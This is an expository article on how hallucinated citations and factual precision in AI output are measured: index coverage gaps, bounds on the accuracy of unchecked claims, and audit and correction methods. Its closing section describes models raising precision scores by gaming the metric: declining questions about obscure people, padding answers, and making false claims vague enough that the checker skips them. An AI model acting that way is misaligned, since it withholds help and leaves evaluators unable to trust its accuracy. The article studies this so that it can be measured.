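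Citing afterwards can also hide where a statement came from. If a model writes a fact from memory and then finds a page that supports it, the fact passes both citation recall and precision. The reader can check the fact, which is the main purpose of a citation, but the model didn't get it from the page.

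## When a cited source is missing from the index

An existence check tests whether a cited source is real, not whether it supports the claim. The checker extracts the reference from the answer, puts it into a standard form and looks it up in an index, such as a database of court decisions or scientific papers. If nothing matches, many evaluations count the source as fabricated. But a real source may be missing from the index, so the result depends on the index's coverage.

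### How a lookup works

American case law is a convenient example because its citations are short and regular. "576 U.S. 644" means page 644 in volume 576 of the United States Reports, which contains the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* looks up such citations in a database of about 18 million. A program finds the citations in a text and corrects their format, for example from "576 US 644" to "576 U.S. 644". The service then reports one of five outcomes.

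| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Found | 576 U.S. 644 |
| Valid format, but not found | 1 U.S. 200 |
| Unknown series of law reports | 33 Umbrella 422 |
| Several matches | 1 H. 150, where "H." can stand for reports from Ohio, Hawaii or New York |
| Not looked up | Any citation after the first 250 in a request |

An evaluator that treats every result except "found" as invented would count the 251st citation as a hallucination. "Not found" is ambiguous too, because the service returns it both for nonexistent citations and for real decisions missing from its database. According to Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, many US opinions are available only through the paid services Westlaw and Lexis, and some are missing even from those.

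### Why lookups fail

A lookup can fail because the model invented the source, the reference is garbled, the source has since disappeared, or the database has a gap. Some definitions do not distinguish between these cases. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, defines a citation as hallucinated if "no authoritative scholarly source can be found" that matches its essential details. Applied literally, this definition would count a citation to a real source as hallucinated if the index lacked that source.

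Garbled references can make an audit greatly overcount fabricated citations. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no real source, but corrected the result that November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026). The first audit had used a program that extracted references from PDFs and often misread their identifiers. The second used the files from which the PDFs were produced, and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 13 was among the 939 citations that the first audit had called "phantoms".

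The second audit's automatic checks left 326 references in doubt, and İlter then reviewed these by hand.

| Result of the review | References |
|---|---|
| Real, and found on a closer look | 189 |
| Blog posts, technical reports, theses and similar material | 79 |
| Real, but missing from the indexes | 19 |
| Real, but with a damaged entry | 18 |
| Fabricated | 13 |
| Real, but with an altered title or author | 4 |
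| Unresolved | 4 |

An AI assistant drafted these verdicts and İlter reviewed them, so a few may be wrong, but far too few to bring the rate back to 17%.

A successful lookup can also mislead. Nine of the 13 fabricated references combined details of real papers with invented ones, and two of those nine included the real paper's identifier. A checker that looked up only the identifier would have accepted both.

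Automatic tools often flag real references and miss problematic ones. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 real references. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 problematic ones but also flagged 36 real ones. When the machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) screened submissions, its checker flagged real papers whose titles the authors had translated into English, so at least three people reviewed every submission with a flagged reference.

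Researchers can estimate an overall rate of hallucination without judging each reference. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match 111 million references from scientific papers to database records. A small, steady share had no match even before chatbots became common. The team treated this share as the method's normal error rate and counted only the later rise above it as hallucination. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. This approach cannot identify which references are invented. It also assumes that the normal error rate stayed the same, so the estimate would be too high if authors had started to cite more material outside the databases.

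### The same citations checked against two indexes

In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) measured the effect of the index by changing only the index. Four language models each answered 100 questions about Ukrainian law. A program extracted the statute articles that each response cited and looked them up in a citation graph, a database that records which articles Ukrainian court decisions cite. A response's score is the share of its citations that appear in the graph.

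The first graph, from May 2026, had about 467,000 citation records from roughly 33,000 decisions. Ten weeks later, a rebuilt graph had 331 million records from 58 million decisions. The table gives each model's average score.

| Model | Sparse graph | Dense graph |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.855 | 0.997 |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 0.823 | 0.998 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 0.791 | 0.989 |

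The models seem to invent 15% to 21% of their citations when these are checked against the sparse graph. Checking the same responses against the dense graph lowers the rate to about 1% or less and moves Haiku from first place to third.

The sparse graph also made the models look unreliable in family and labour law, because it contained few citations to those codes. With the dense graph, nearly all of the models' averages in individual areas of law were a perfect 1.00.

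An earlier version of the paper reported the sparse results as hallucination rates. These rates looked plausible, partly because they were close to the 17% to 33% that other researchers had found for legal research tools.

To find out which graph was right, Ovcharov checked flagged citations against a separate registry of legislation. For the sparse graph, this check covered LEX Chat, a fifth system that retrieves court decisions before it answers. Ovcharov had excluded LEX Chat from the comparison because it searches the same collection of decisions that the graph comes from. The sparse graph flagged 54 of LEX Chat's citations, all of them to real articles. In one case, LEX Chat answered a question about customs violations by citing the six consecutive articles on that subject. The graph contained none of them, so the response scored zero.

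The dense graph flagged only four citations, one from each of the four models.

| Flagged citation | What the registry showed |
|---|---|
| Housing Code, article 393 | Invented: the code ends at article 193 |
| Civil Code, article 1522 | Invented: the code ends at article 1308 |
| Labour Code, article 210 | Real, but no decision in the graph cites it |
| Labour Code, article 261 | Unclear: the code runs to article 265, but the registry has no text for 261 in any edition |

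Ukraine may have repealed article 261, in which case the model cited outdated law. The registry's older records may also be incomplete, so Ovcharov left the question open.

### Why rarely cited sources look invented

A source enters the graph if the database has collected at least one record that names it. Suppose each record has the same chance *p* of being collected, independently of the others, and *k* records name the source. All *k* are missing with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that the source is in the graph is

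1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The sparse graph had about 0.15% as many records as the dense one, so *p* is about 0.0015.

| Records naming the source (*k*) | Chance that it is in the graph |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 78% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% |

A real article with only 10 records is therefore missing 98.5% of the time, and a checker that treats missing articles as invented will nearly always reject it. Suppose two models cite only real articles, but one cites articles with 1,000 records each and the other cites articles with 100 each. Their expected scores are 78% and 14%. A model therefore scores higher if it cites the articles that courts cite most often.

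Ovcharov tested this explanation by drawing random samples of different sizes from the dense graph. At the size of the sparse graph, the predicted scores differed from the measured ones by only 0.018 on average, although the only information the calculation used about the models was what they had cited. A sample would need about 9.6 million records, 20 times as many as the sparse graph had, to bring all four models within 0.05 of their scores on the full graph.

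Real databases grow by adding whole decisions, often by court or by year, rather than by uniform sampling, so related articles tend to be missing together, like the six on customs offences. The sparse graph also lacked several war crimes articles that Ovcharov describes as among the most heavily litigated. Uniform sampling would rarely miss those. The formula predicts the average scores well but is less reliable for predicting which articles will be missing.

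### Can an existence check rank models?

Ovcharov also resampled the 100 questions 5,000 times to see whether the differences between models could be due to chance. No pair of models differed significantly at any graph size tested.

Scores vary with a sparse index, but they mostly measure the index's gaps. A flag is much more likely to be meaningful with a dense index, but there are too few flags to separate the models. On the dense graph, every model had one missing citation, including Nova Lite, which came last. Its score of 0.989 matches one complete failure among its 91 responses with citations, so the missing citation was probably the only citation in that response.

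Ovcharov concludes that no level of coverage makes this kind of check both valid and able to distinguish models. The data support a narrower conclusion, because these four models invented almost no article numbers and so there was little to distinguish. A dense index could still separate them from a model that invented one citation in ten, and Ovcharov accepts that more questions might reveal smaller differences.

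The study covers one country, where most law is in numbered codes. Ovcharov expects the problem to be worse in countries that rely on case law, where indexes are patchier. The program also recognized only articles of 16 codes and the constitution, so a model could invent an entire law without losing points. Nobody can repeat the sparse half of the experiment, because the rebuilt graph overwrote the old one. This is a good reason to publish the date and size of the index with every score.

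### Checkers that can abstain

A checker can avoid some false accusations by answering "uncertain". In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested this on a benchmark of scientific references. Most of the hallucinated entries are altered versions of real references. The main test set has 1,119 references, about 54% of them hallucinated. The detection rate is the share of hallucinated references that a checker flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of real ones that it flags.

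| Checker | Detection rate | False-positive rate | References decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 100% |
| bibtex-updater | 99.2% | 5.6% | 86% |

The rates exclude references on which the checker abstained. The language models worked from memory, except where the table mentions lookups. The last row shows a rule-based program that searches databases. Kim and colleagues developed this program alongside the benchmark, so they treat its results as an upper limit and do not rank it against the others.

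bibtex-updater left 154 references undecided, mainly because the databases had no matching record, so a larger index should reduce such abstentions. A language model abstains when its confidence is low, and how often it does so depends partly on the prompt. In a smaller test, rewording the prompt raised Sonnet 4.6's share of "uncertain" answers from 2.0% to 8.7%.

The treatment of these 154 references changes bibtex-updater's results considerably.

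| Treatment of undecided references | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 99.2% | 5.6% |
| Count them as real | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Count them as hallucinated | 98.7% | 14.0% |

These rates imply that roughly 105 of the 154 were hallucinated and the other 49 were real. A missing verdict was a fairly good warning sign in this test largely because more than half of the references were hallucinated. Kim and colleagues consider 2% more realistic for conference papers. If bibtex-updater abstained on real and hallucinated references there at the same rates as in the test, only about 4% of its undecided references would be hallucinated.

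Searching several databases helps only if the checker combines the results well. Kim and colleagues looked up every reference in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. When they flagged references missing from at least one of the three, they caught 83.5% of the hallucinated references but also flagged 72.9% of the real ones. When they flagged only references missing from all three, the false-positive rate fell to 4.9%, but the detection rate fell to 25.1% because many of the altered references kept a real title. bibtex-updater does better by also checking for details that contradict the record it finds.

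A language model that checks references from memory also has coverage gaps. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which appeared after its training data ended. The rates for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 barely changed. Their training data is more recent, but Kim and colleagues could not tell whether the models had memorized the papers or were better at judging unfamiliar ones.

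### Dead and invented web addresses

A web address that no longer works may once have led to a real page. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to separate dead links from invented ones. Their program tried to open each address and, if that failed, searched the archive. It classified the link as "stale" if it found an archived copy, which showed that the page had existed, and as hallucinated if it found none. It did not count pages as dead when the site refused access, since many publishers block automated visitors.

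The team tested ten systems that search the web. The table shows four of them, all now fairly old.

| System | Addresses that failed | Stale | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |

OpenAI Deep Research cited more failed web addresses than GPT-4o Search Preview, but most of them had archived copies, so they had once worked. None of GPT-4o's failed addresses had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues suggest that Deep Research was citing pages from a partly outdated search index, while GPT-4o was producing addresses without retrieving them. They could not inspect either system to confirm this.

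The archive is also an incomplete index. If it never saved a real page that later disappeared, the test counts the address as hallucinated. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this but call their rates conservative lower bounds, partly because they excluded sites that blocked the program. That argument is weak, since nearly all of the blocked pages they later checked were live, and excluding live pages does not lower the count of invented ones. The true rates could be higher or lower. Amani and colleagues, who used the same test in their study of donated conversations, describe unarchived addresses as "likely, rather than definitively" hallucinated.

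Models can use such a check to correct their own citations. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool called urlhealth, which tests URLs while the model is writing. The share of URLs the tool classed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These low rates leave out many addresses that urlhealth could not classify. The tool searches the archive only when a site reports that the page does not exist, and it labels most other failures "unknown". That label covered 10% to 20% of the addresses in the models' final answers. Rao and colleagues opened a separate sample of 600 "unknown" addresses in an automated browser, and 89% led to live pages or to working sites that blocked access.

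## What the checked claims reveal about the unchecked ones

Unless an evaluator follows up on the unchecked claims, as Rao and colleagues did with their "unknown" addresses, readers can judge those claims only from the score on the checked ones. A short equation shows how much they can infer from that score.

Let θ be the share of all factual claims in the output that are true, *c* the verification coverage, *p* the precision on checked claims, and *u* the share of unchecked claims that are true. If every verdict is correct, the checked claims contribute c·p to the total and the unchecked ones contribute (1 − c)·u, so

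θ = c·p + (1 − c)·u

The evaluation measures *c* and *p* but not *u*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Without an assumption about *u*, we know only that

c·p ≤ θ ≤ c·p + 1 − c

### The ranges for systems A and B

In the invented example from the first section, A had verdicts on 40 of its 100 claims and B on 80.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (*c*) | 40% | 80% |
| Precision on checked claims (*p*) | 95% | 90% |
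| Overall accuracy if every unchecked claim is false | 38% | 72% |
| Overall accuracy if every unchecked claim is true | 98% | 92% |

B's range lies inside A's, so either system could be more accurate. If both have the same *u*, A is more accurate when 0.38 + 0.60*u* exceeds 0.72 + 0.20*u*, that is, when *u* is above 85%. In *FactBench*, annotators found only 57% of the undecidable units factual, and at that rate A's accuracy would be 72% and B's 83%.

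The value of *u* can differ between the two systems. To be ahead, A would need 57% of its unchecked claims to be true if all of B's were false, and 90% if all of B's were true.

Rearranging the equation gives the amount by which precision overstates accuracy:

p − θ = (1 − c)·(p − u)

If half of the unchecked claims are true, precision overstates A's accuracy by 27 points and B's by 8. High coverage limits this error even when the unchecked claims are much less likely to be true than the checked ones.

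These bounds come from research on surveys that some people do not answer. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes sampling error, which shrinks as a study grows, from identification problems, which remain however much data of the same kind the researcher collects. Missing answers cause an identification problem. If A made 10,000 claims and the checker settled the same share, its range would still be 38% to 98%, because the width always equals the share without a verdict. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) derives equivalent bounds for ratings on a fixed scale and shows that no narrower bounds are valid without further information.

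Some statisticians have found such ranges too wide to be useful. William Cochran helped propose a worst-case analysis of survey non-response in 1954, then played it down in 1977 for this reason. Manski, who began the formal study of these ranges in 1989, replies that a wide range shows what the data can support. Researchers can narrow it by adding assumptions, but stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible.

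*AgenticFinBench* already reports a bound of this type. Its "unconfirmed rate" counts both the claims that the auditor classed as hallucinated and those it could not settle. This rate is an upper limit on hallucinations as the benchmark defines them, but not on all errors, because a wrong figure copied from a tool counts as grounded.

### Wrong verdicts

So far, we have assumed that every verdict is correct. If up to a tenth of each system's verdicts are wrong (4 claims for A and 8 for B), A's range widens to 34–100% and B's to 64–100%. B's range grows more because B has twice as many verdicts.

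Wrong verdicts also tend to shift the score in a particular direction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by its sensitivity *q₁*, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity *q₀*, the share of incorrect answers it rejects. The same formula works for claims. If the real accuracy of the checked claims is *a*, the judge will on average report

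p = q₁·a + (1 − q₀)·(1 − a)

Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct outputs and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. It overestimates a model's accuracy when the real accuracy is below 75% and underestimates it when the real accuracy is above that. A model that is right half the time would score 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%, so a real gap of 40 points would look like 24.

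Solving for *a* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

a = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The two rates must be those of the checker being used. Correcting A's 95% with the example rates would give an impossible 108%, because a judge that accepts only 90% of true claims should not accept 95% of all claims except by chance. Lee and colleagues estimate the rates from human labels and include the uncertainty of those estimates in the final interval. With the example rates and a raw score of 30%, they need about 200 labels for an interval narrower than ten points. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that an evaluator who knows only limits on the two rates can derive limits on the true share.

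The correction improves *p* but doesn't help estimate *u*. Lee and colleagues assume that people can judge every answer, so their method doesn't cover claims that nobody can settle.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* measured both wrongly refuted and wrongly accepted claims. Its system compared claims with European heart guidelines, and the team reviewed all 606 "refuted" verdicts from repeated runs. Of these, 284 (47%) concerned real hallucinations. The verifier had misjudged another 235 claims, an outside source supported 50, and 37 followed a different edition of a guideline. An estimated 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong.

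If A's and B's verdicts had these error rates, and the refuted claims that were not hallucinations counted as true, A's range would still be about 38–98% and B's would move to 74–94%. More than half of the "contradicted" verdicts would be wrong, but the ranges would hardly change because there are so few of these verdicts.

### When claims are missing at random

Anyone who treats *p* as the accuracy of the whole output assumes that *u* equals *p*. This is true if true and false claims are equally likely to get a verdict:

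P(verdict | true) = P(verdict | false)

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when researchers can ignore the process that causes missing data. Statisticians now distinguish three situations, which *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* traces to Rubin. Data are missing completely at random if every value has the same chance of being missing. They are missing at random if that chance depends only on things the researcher has recorded, such as the topic. They are missing not at random if the chance still depends on the missing value, even among cases with the same recorded information.

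When claims are missing at random, an evaluator can correct the score by topic. Suppose half of A's claims are about well-documented subjects and half are about obscure ones.

| Subject (invented) | Claims | With a verdict | Supported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented | 50 | 35 | 34 | 97% |
| Obscure | 50 | 5 | 4 | 80% |

If true and false claims within each group are equally likely to get a verdict, the evaluator can apply each group's precision to all 50 of its claims. A's estimated accuracy then falls from 95% to 89%. This estimate is rough because the 80% is based on only five claims.

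No such correction is available when being checkable depends on being true. Let *r* be the number of times likelier a true claim is to get a verdict than a false one. Then

p / (1 − p) = r · θ / (1 − θ)

The left side is the odds that a checked claim is true, which for A are 38 to 2, or 19 to 1. If true claims are twice as likely as false ones to get a verdict, the odds for all claims are only 9.5 to 1.

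| *r* | A's overall accuracy | Accuracy of A's unchecked claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | 99% |
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 87% |
| 5 | 79% | 69% |
| 10 | 66% | 46% |
| 31 | 38% | 0% |

A's verdicts fit every row equally well, so the evaluator cannot estimate *r* from them.

Whether A or B is more accurate depends on what we assume they have in common. If they have the same *r*, A is always more accurate, because dividing both systems' odds by the same number does not change their order. If they have the same *u*, B is more accurate unless *u* exceeds 85%. Both assumptions seem neutral, and the verdicts provide no evidence for one over the other.

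### Which way the bias runs

Unchecked claims are likely to be false more often than checked ones, for two main reasons. Obscure facts are harder to check, and models are more likely to get them wrong. There may also be nothing online to contradict an invented detail. Both make *r* greater than 1, so precision on checked claims overestimates precision on all claims.

Other mechanisms can have the opposite effect, leaving true claims unchecked more often than false ones. A vague statement is harder to check than a precise one but also more likely to be true. For example, "the bridge opened in the 1960s" is more likely to be true than any exact date. Some rules for verdicts also make false claims easier to settle than true ones. Under VeriScore's definitions, accepting a claim requires evidence for every part of it, while evidence against one part can be enough to reject it. A true claim with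 evidence for only three of its four details is therefore judged inconclusive.

Most measurements, including the accuracy scores from Amani and colleagues and the manual searches in *Factcheck-Bench*, suggest that the unchecked claims are worse. But both studies cover claims that a checker looked at, so they provide little evidence about claims that an extractor never listed, which make up half of A's unchecked total.

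The size of the difference also varies between systems. In *AgenticFinBench*, the auditor looked for further evidence on claims that had no support in the agent's own record. It confirmed 43% of them for one agent and 91% for another, with the others in between. Lacking support in the record is different from lacking a verdict, but such a wide spread makes it risky to use another system's *u*.

### Patients without a biopsy

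Medical researchers call a version of this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains it with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which shows whether a man has cancer, only if his PSA is above a threshold, so researchers know little about the cancers the test misses. If they leave out everyone without a biopsy, they overestimate the test's sensitivity and underestimate its specificity, according to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*.

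*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a widely used correction that Begg and Greenes devised. For each test result, researchers use the proportion of verified patients who have the disease to estimate how many unverified patients with that result have it.

| PSA result (invented) | Men | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
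| High | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Low | 900 | 90 | 3 | 30 |

Among the men with a biopsy, the test appears to catch 40 of 43 cancers, or 93%. After the correction, it catches 40 of 70, or 57%. If the 90 biopsies had found two cancers instead of three, the corrected figure would have been 67%, and if they had found four, it would have been 50%. The method is therefore unreliable when few of the verified patients are false negatives. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a real study of a needle test for breast cancer, the correction lowered sensitivity from 97% to 86%.

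The method can work for claims if experts verify at least a few of the unchecked ones in every group, choosing them without regard to whether they look true. It therefore cannot help a reader who has only the published precision and coverage.

### Search results that nobody judged

Researchers test search engines on collections too large for anyone to judge every document. Their usual measures count an unjudged document as irrelevant, much as some evaluators count an inconclusive claim as an error. In *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, Buckley and Voorhees (2004) proposed bpref, a measure that ignores unjudged documents and depends on how often a system ranks documents judged irrelevant above those judged relevant.

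To test bpref, Buckley and Voorhees deleted judgments at random from three collections. Scores on the usual measures fell steadily as they deleted more. The bpref scores changed more slowly, and its ranking of systems stayed almost the same until they had deleted about half of the judgments in one collection and three quarters in another.

Because the deletions were random, the remaining judgments were a fair sample, so the test does not show how bpref performs when the missing judgments differ from the rest. Buckley and Voorhees note that bpref is valid if, for a given system and rank, relevant and irrelevant documents are equally likely to have been judged, and they warn that a new kind of search engine might break this condition. In *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues (2007) later studied judgments biased against some systems. They automatically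 built an unbiased set from these judgments, and it gave more accurate evaluations than bpref.

The problem has returned with chatbots that answer from retrieved documents. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) reports that missing judgments distort tests of whether a chatbot had enough material to answer, and that the distortion is greater for better search systems.

Like bpref, precision on checked claims ignores items that have no label. It can rank systems fairly when the missing verdicts are like the others, but it can mislead when one system makes more claims that checkers fail to settle. Correcting biased labels automatically is riskier for claims than for documents, because a false claim can read just like a true one, whereas a program may be able to predict a document's relevance from its text.

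### Auditing a random sample

The most direct remedy is to check some of the unchecked claims. Suppose experts take a random 30 of A's 60 unchecked claims and find 18 true, 6 false and 6 that they cannot resolve. The share of true claims in the sample is then between 60% and 80%, depending on how many of the 6 unresolved claims are true.

| | If the unresolved claims are false | If they are true |
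|---|---|---|
| True claims in the sample | 18/30 = 60% | 24/30 = 80% |
| A's overall accuracy | 0.38 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 74% | 0.38 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 86% |
| Margin of error for these 100 claims | ±8 points | ±6 points |
| Margin of error for A in general | ±11 points | ±9 points |

The audit reduces A's range from 60 points to 12 before sampling error. For a random sample of *n* out of *N* unchecked claims, of which a share *û* is true, the standard error of the overall accuracy is

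(1 − c) · √[(1 − n/N) · û(1 − û) / (n − 1)]

With *n* = 30 and *N* = 60, this is 3.9 points at the lower end and 3.2 at the upper end. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margins in the third row, so A's accuracy on these 100 claims is probably between 66% and 92%.

The last row treats the 100 claims as a sample of everything A might write, which widens the range to 63–95%. This range still assumes the claims are independent, but claims in the same answer are often right or wrong together, so the real uncertainty is usually larger.

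The audit still does not show which system is better, since A's range of 74–86% lies inside B's range of 72–92%. B has only 20 unchecked claims, so experts could check them all.

The sample must come from all the unchecked claims. The extractor never listed 30 of A's 60 unchecked claims, so someone has to read the answers and write those down before drawing the sample. An audit of only the inconclusive claims would miss whatever the extractor tends to leave out.

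Experts who audit the unchecked claims may also apply a different standard from the automatic checker, and mixing two standards can bias the result. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a medical example, a study of lung scans in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the reference test for blood clots. For the other 74, the researchers relied on later signs of a clot. To guard against this bias, the experts should also recheck some of the checked claims.

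### Weighting an uneven sample

Auditors can learn more from the same amount of work by checking suspicious claims more often, as long as they correct for the uneven sampling. The cardiology study used this approach to estimate how many wrong claims its verifier had accepted. A second model reviewed 300 accepted claims and disputed 11. A physician then judged all 11 disputed claims and a random 89 of the others, without seeing the models' verdicts.

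| Second model's view | Claims | Reviewed | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the verifier | 289 | 89 | 2 | 2.2% |
| Disputed the verdict | 11 | 11 | 3 | 27.3% |

Simply pooling the reviews gives 5 errors in 100, or 5.0%. But disputed claims were 11% of those reviewed and only 3.7% of the 300. Weighting each error rate by the group's real share gives

(289/300) × 2.2% + (11/300) × 27.3% = 3.2%

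The study states that pooling would overstate the rate "roughly threefold", but its numbers give a factor of about 1.6. The disputed group's share of the sample, not the rate, was three times too large.

The 95% interval is wide, from 0.7% to 6.7%, because it rests on five errors and one physician's judgement. If the estimate holds for all 14,274 accepted claims, about 450 of them are wrong. The audit of refuted claims found 284 real hallucinations, so the verifier may have accepted more wrong claims than it correctly refuted, although the interval also allows the reverse.

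This audit covered claims already judged "supported", not inconclusive ones, but the same weighting would work for A's unchecked claims. Auditors could treat the never-extracted and the inconclusive claims as separate groups, sample more heavily from whichever seems more varied, and weight each result by the size of its group.

### Prediction-powered inference

When thousands of claims are unchecked, a language model can estimate which are true, and experts can correct its estimate with a small sample. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a general method for this. For the share of true claims, the estimate is

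û = (average model rating, all unchecked claims) + (average of expert label minus model rating, audited sample)

The second term is the "rectifier", which removes the model's average error.

Suppose a larger test of system A leaves 6,000 claims unchecked, and a model rates 70% of them as true. Experts check a random 300 of these and settle them all. The model had rated 72% of this sample as true, but the experts find that 61% are. The model's figure for the sample is 11 points too high, so subtracting 11 points from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 59% for all 6,000.

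The experts' labels alone would give an estimate of 61%, with a margin of about ±5.5 points. If the experts and the model disagree on 17% of the sample, the combined method has a margin of about ±4.6 points. The margin shrinks because the model can tell true claims from false ones. A model that guessed would add noise.

A later version, PPI++, multiplies the model's ratings by a factor λ. Setting λ = 0 removes the model's ratings from the estimate, and setting λ = 1 gives the formula above. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) explains that with a well-chosen λ and large samples, the interval is never wider than one from human labels alone.

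*The Warrant Gap* (2026) used PPI++ to estimate how often the evidence justified a fact-checker's "supported" verdicts. Based on an audit of 100 verdicts representing 3,620, the estimate was 58.2%, with an interval from 51.3% to 65.1%. The margin of about 7 points is narrower than the roughly 10 points from the 100 labels alone. The paper also audited 150 cases on which different versions of the checker disagreed, but rightly excluded them from the estimate because they were not a random sample. However, the auditor was Google's Gemini model, so the method corrected one model's verdicts to match another's, and any mistakes Gemini made still affect the estimate.

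*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most such methods assume a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier results. Auditors who find several errors on one topic and then check more claims on that topic need a version designed for sampling that does depend on them.

### Claims that no audit can settle

Experts can find evidence that an automatic search missed, but they cannot check a claim about a private conversation that left no record. If they cannot resolve a share *k* of the unchecked claims, the range for overall accuracy is still (1 − c)·k wide, however many claims they audit. In the example, *k* is 20%. Auditing all 60 of A's unchecked claims would remove the sampling error for this set of answers, but if *k* were still 20%, the range would be 12 points wide.

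The share could be much larger. When Song and colleagues rechecked 15 inconclusive claims by hand, 11 remained inconclusive after further searching. If a full audit left the same proportion of A's unchecked claims unresolved, A's range would be 44 points wide.

Prediction-powered inference does not remove the uncertainty about unresolvable claims, because there are no expert labels to correct the model's ratings of them. Auditors can run the calculation twice, counting these claims first as false and then as true, and report both results.

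A vote among several models would not establish whether these claims are true either. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* points out that methods for estimating accuracy from agreement usually assume that raters make independent mistakes. Language models trained on similar text may share false beliefs, so they can agree on a wrong answer.

The experts could resolve 24 of the audited claims, and 18 of those (75%) were true. Assuming that at most 75% of the unresolved claims are true narrows A's range further, lowering its upper limit from 86% to 83%. The assumption is plausible if most unresolved claims are obscure details, but less so if they are mainly a user's own experiences repeated back by the chatbot. The audit cannot test it because there is no evidence for or against the unresolved claims.

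## What happens when models are trained or ranked on precision

Developers train models to raise their precision and use precision to choose between models. Both practices can reward a model for changing which claims it makes, even if its factual knowledge has not improved.

### Four ways to raise precision

Suppose a model writes biographies of five famous people and five obscure people, with 20 claims in each. For each famous person, the evidence supports 18 claims and contradicts the other 2. For each obscure person, it supports 6 and contradicts 14. In the rows below, the model's knowledge stays the same and only its writing changes.

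| What the model does (invented) | Claims extracted | Supported | Precision | Supported and relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes as before | 200 | 120 | 60% | 120 |
| Says less, with five safer claims per person | 50 | 40 | 80% | 40 |
| Declines to write about the obscure people | 100 | 90 | 90% | 90 |
| Adds 20 true but irrelevant claims per person | 400 | 320 | 80% | 120 |
| Rewrites 40 false claims so vaguely that the extractor skips them | 160 | 120 | 75% | 120 |

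Saying less and declining to answer both cut false claims from 80 to 10, and some readers would accept fewer facts in exchange for that. Adding irrelevant claims leaves all 80 errors in place. Rewriting claims vaguely leaves 40 errors and replaces the other 40 with statements that the evaluation never checks.

### Shorter answers and refusals

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that an answer with one claim and an answer with fifty both have a precision of 100% if every claim is correct, but the one-claim answer is much easier to produce. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question. Average precision on six benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, while the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

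A shorter answer can also be an improvement. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gave a model a reward of 1 if retrieved documents contradicted nothing in its answer, and 0 otherwise. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims it dropped had been unsupported. Training also required a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model, because with a weaker one the model gave short, uninformative answers.

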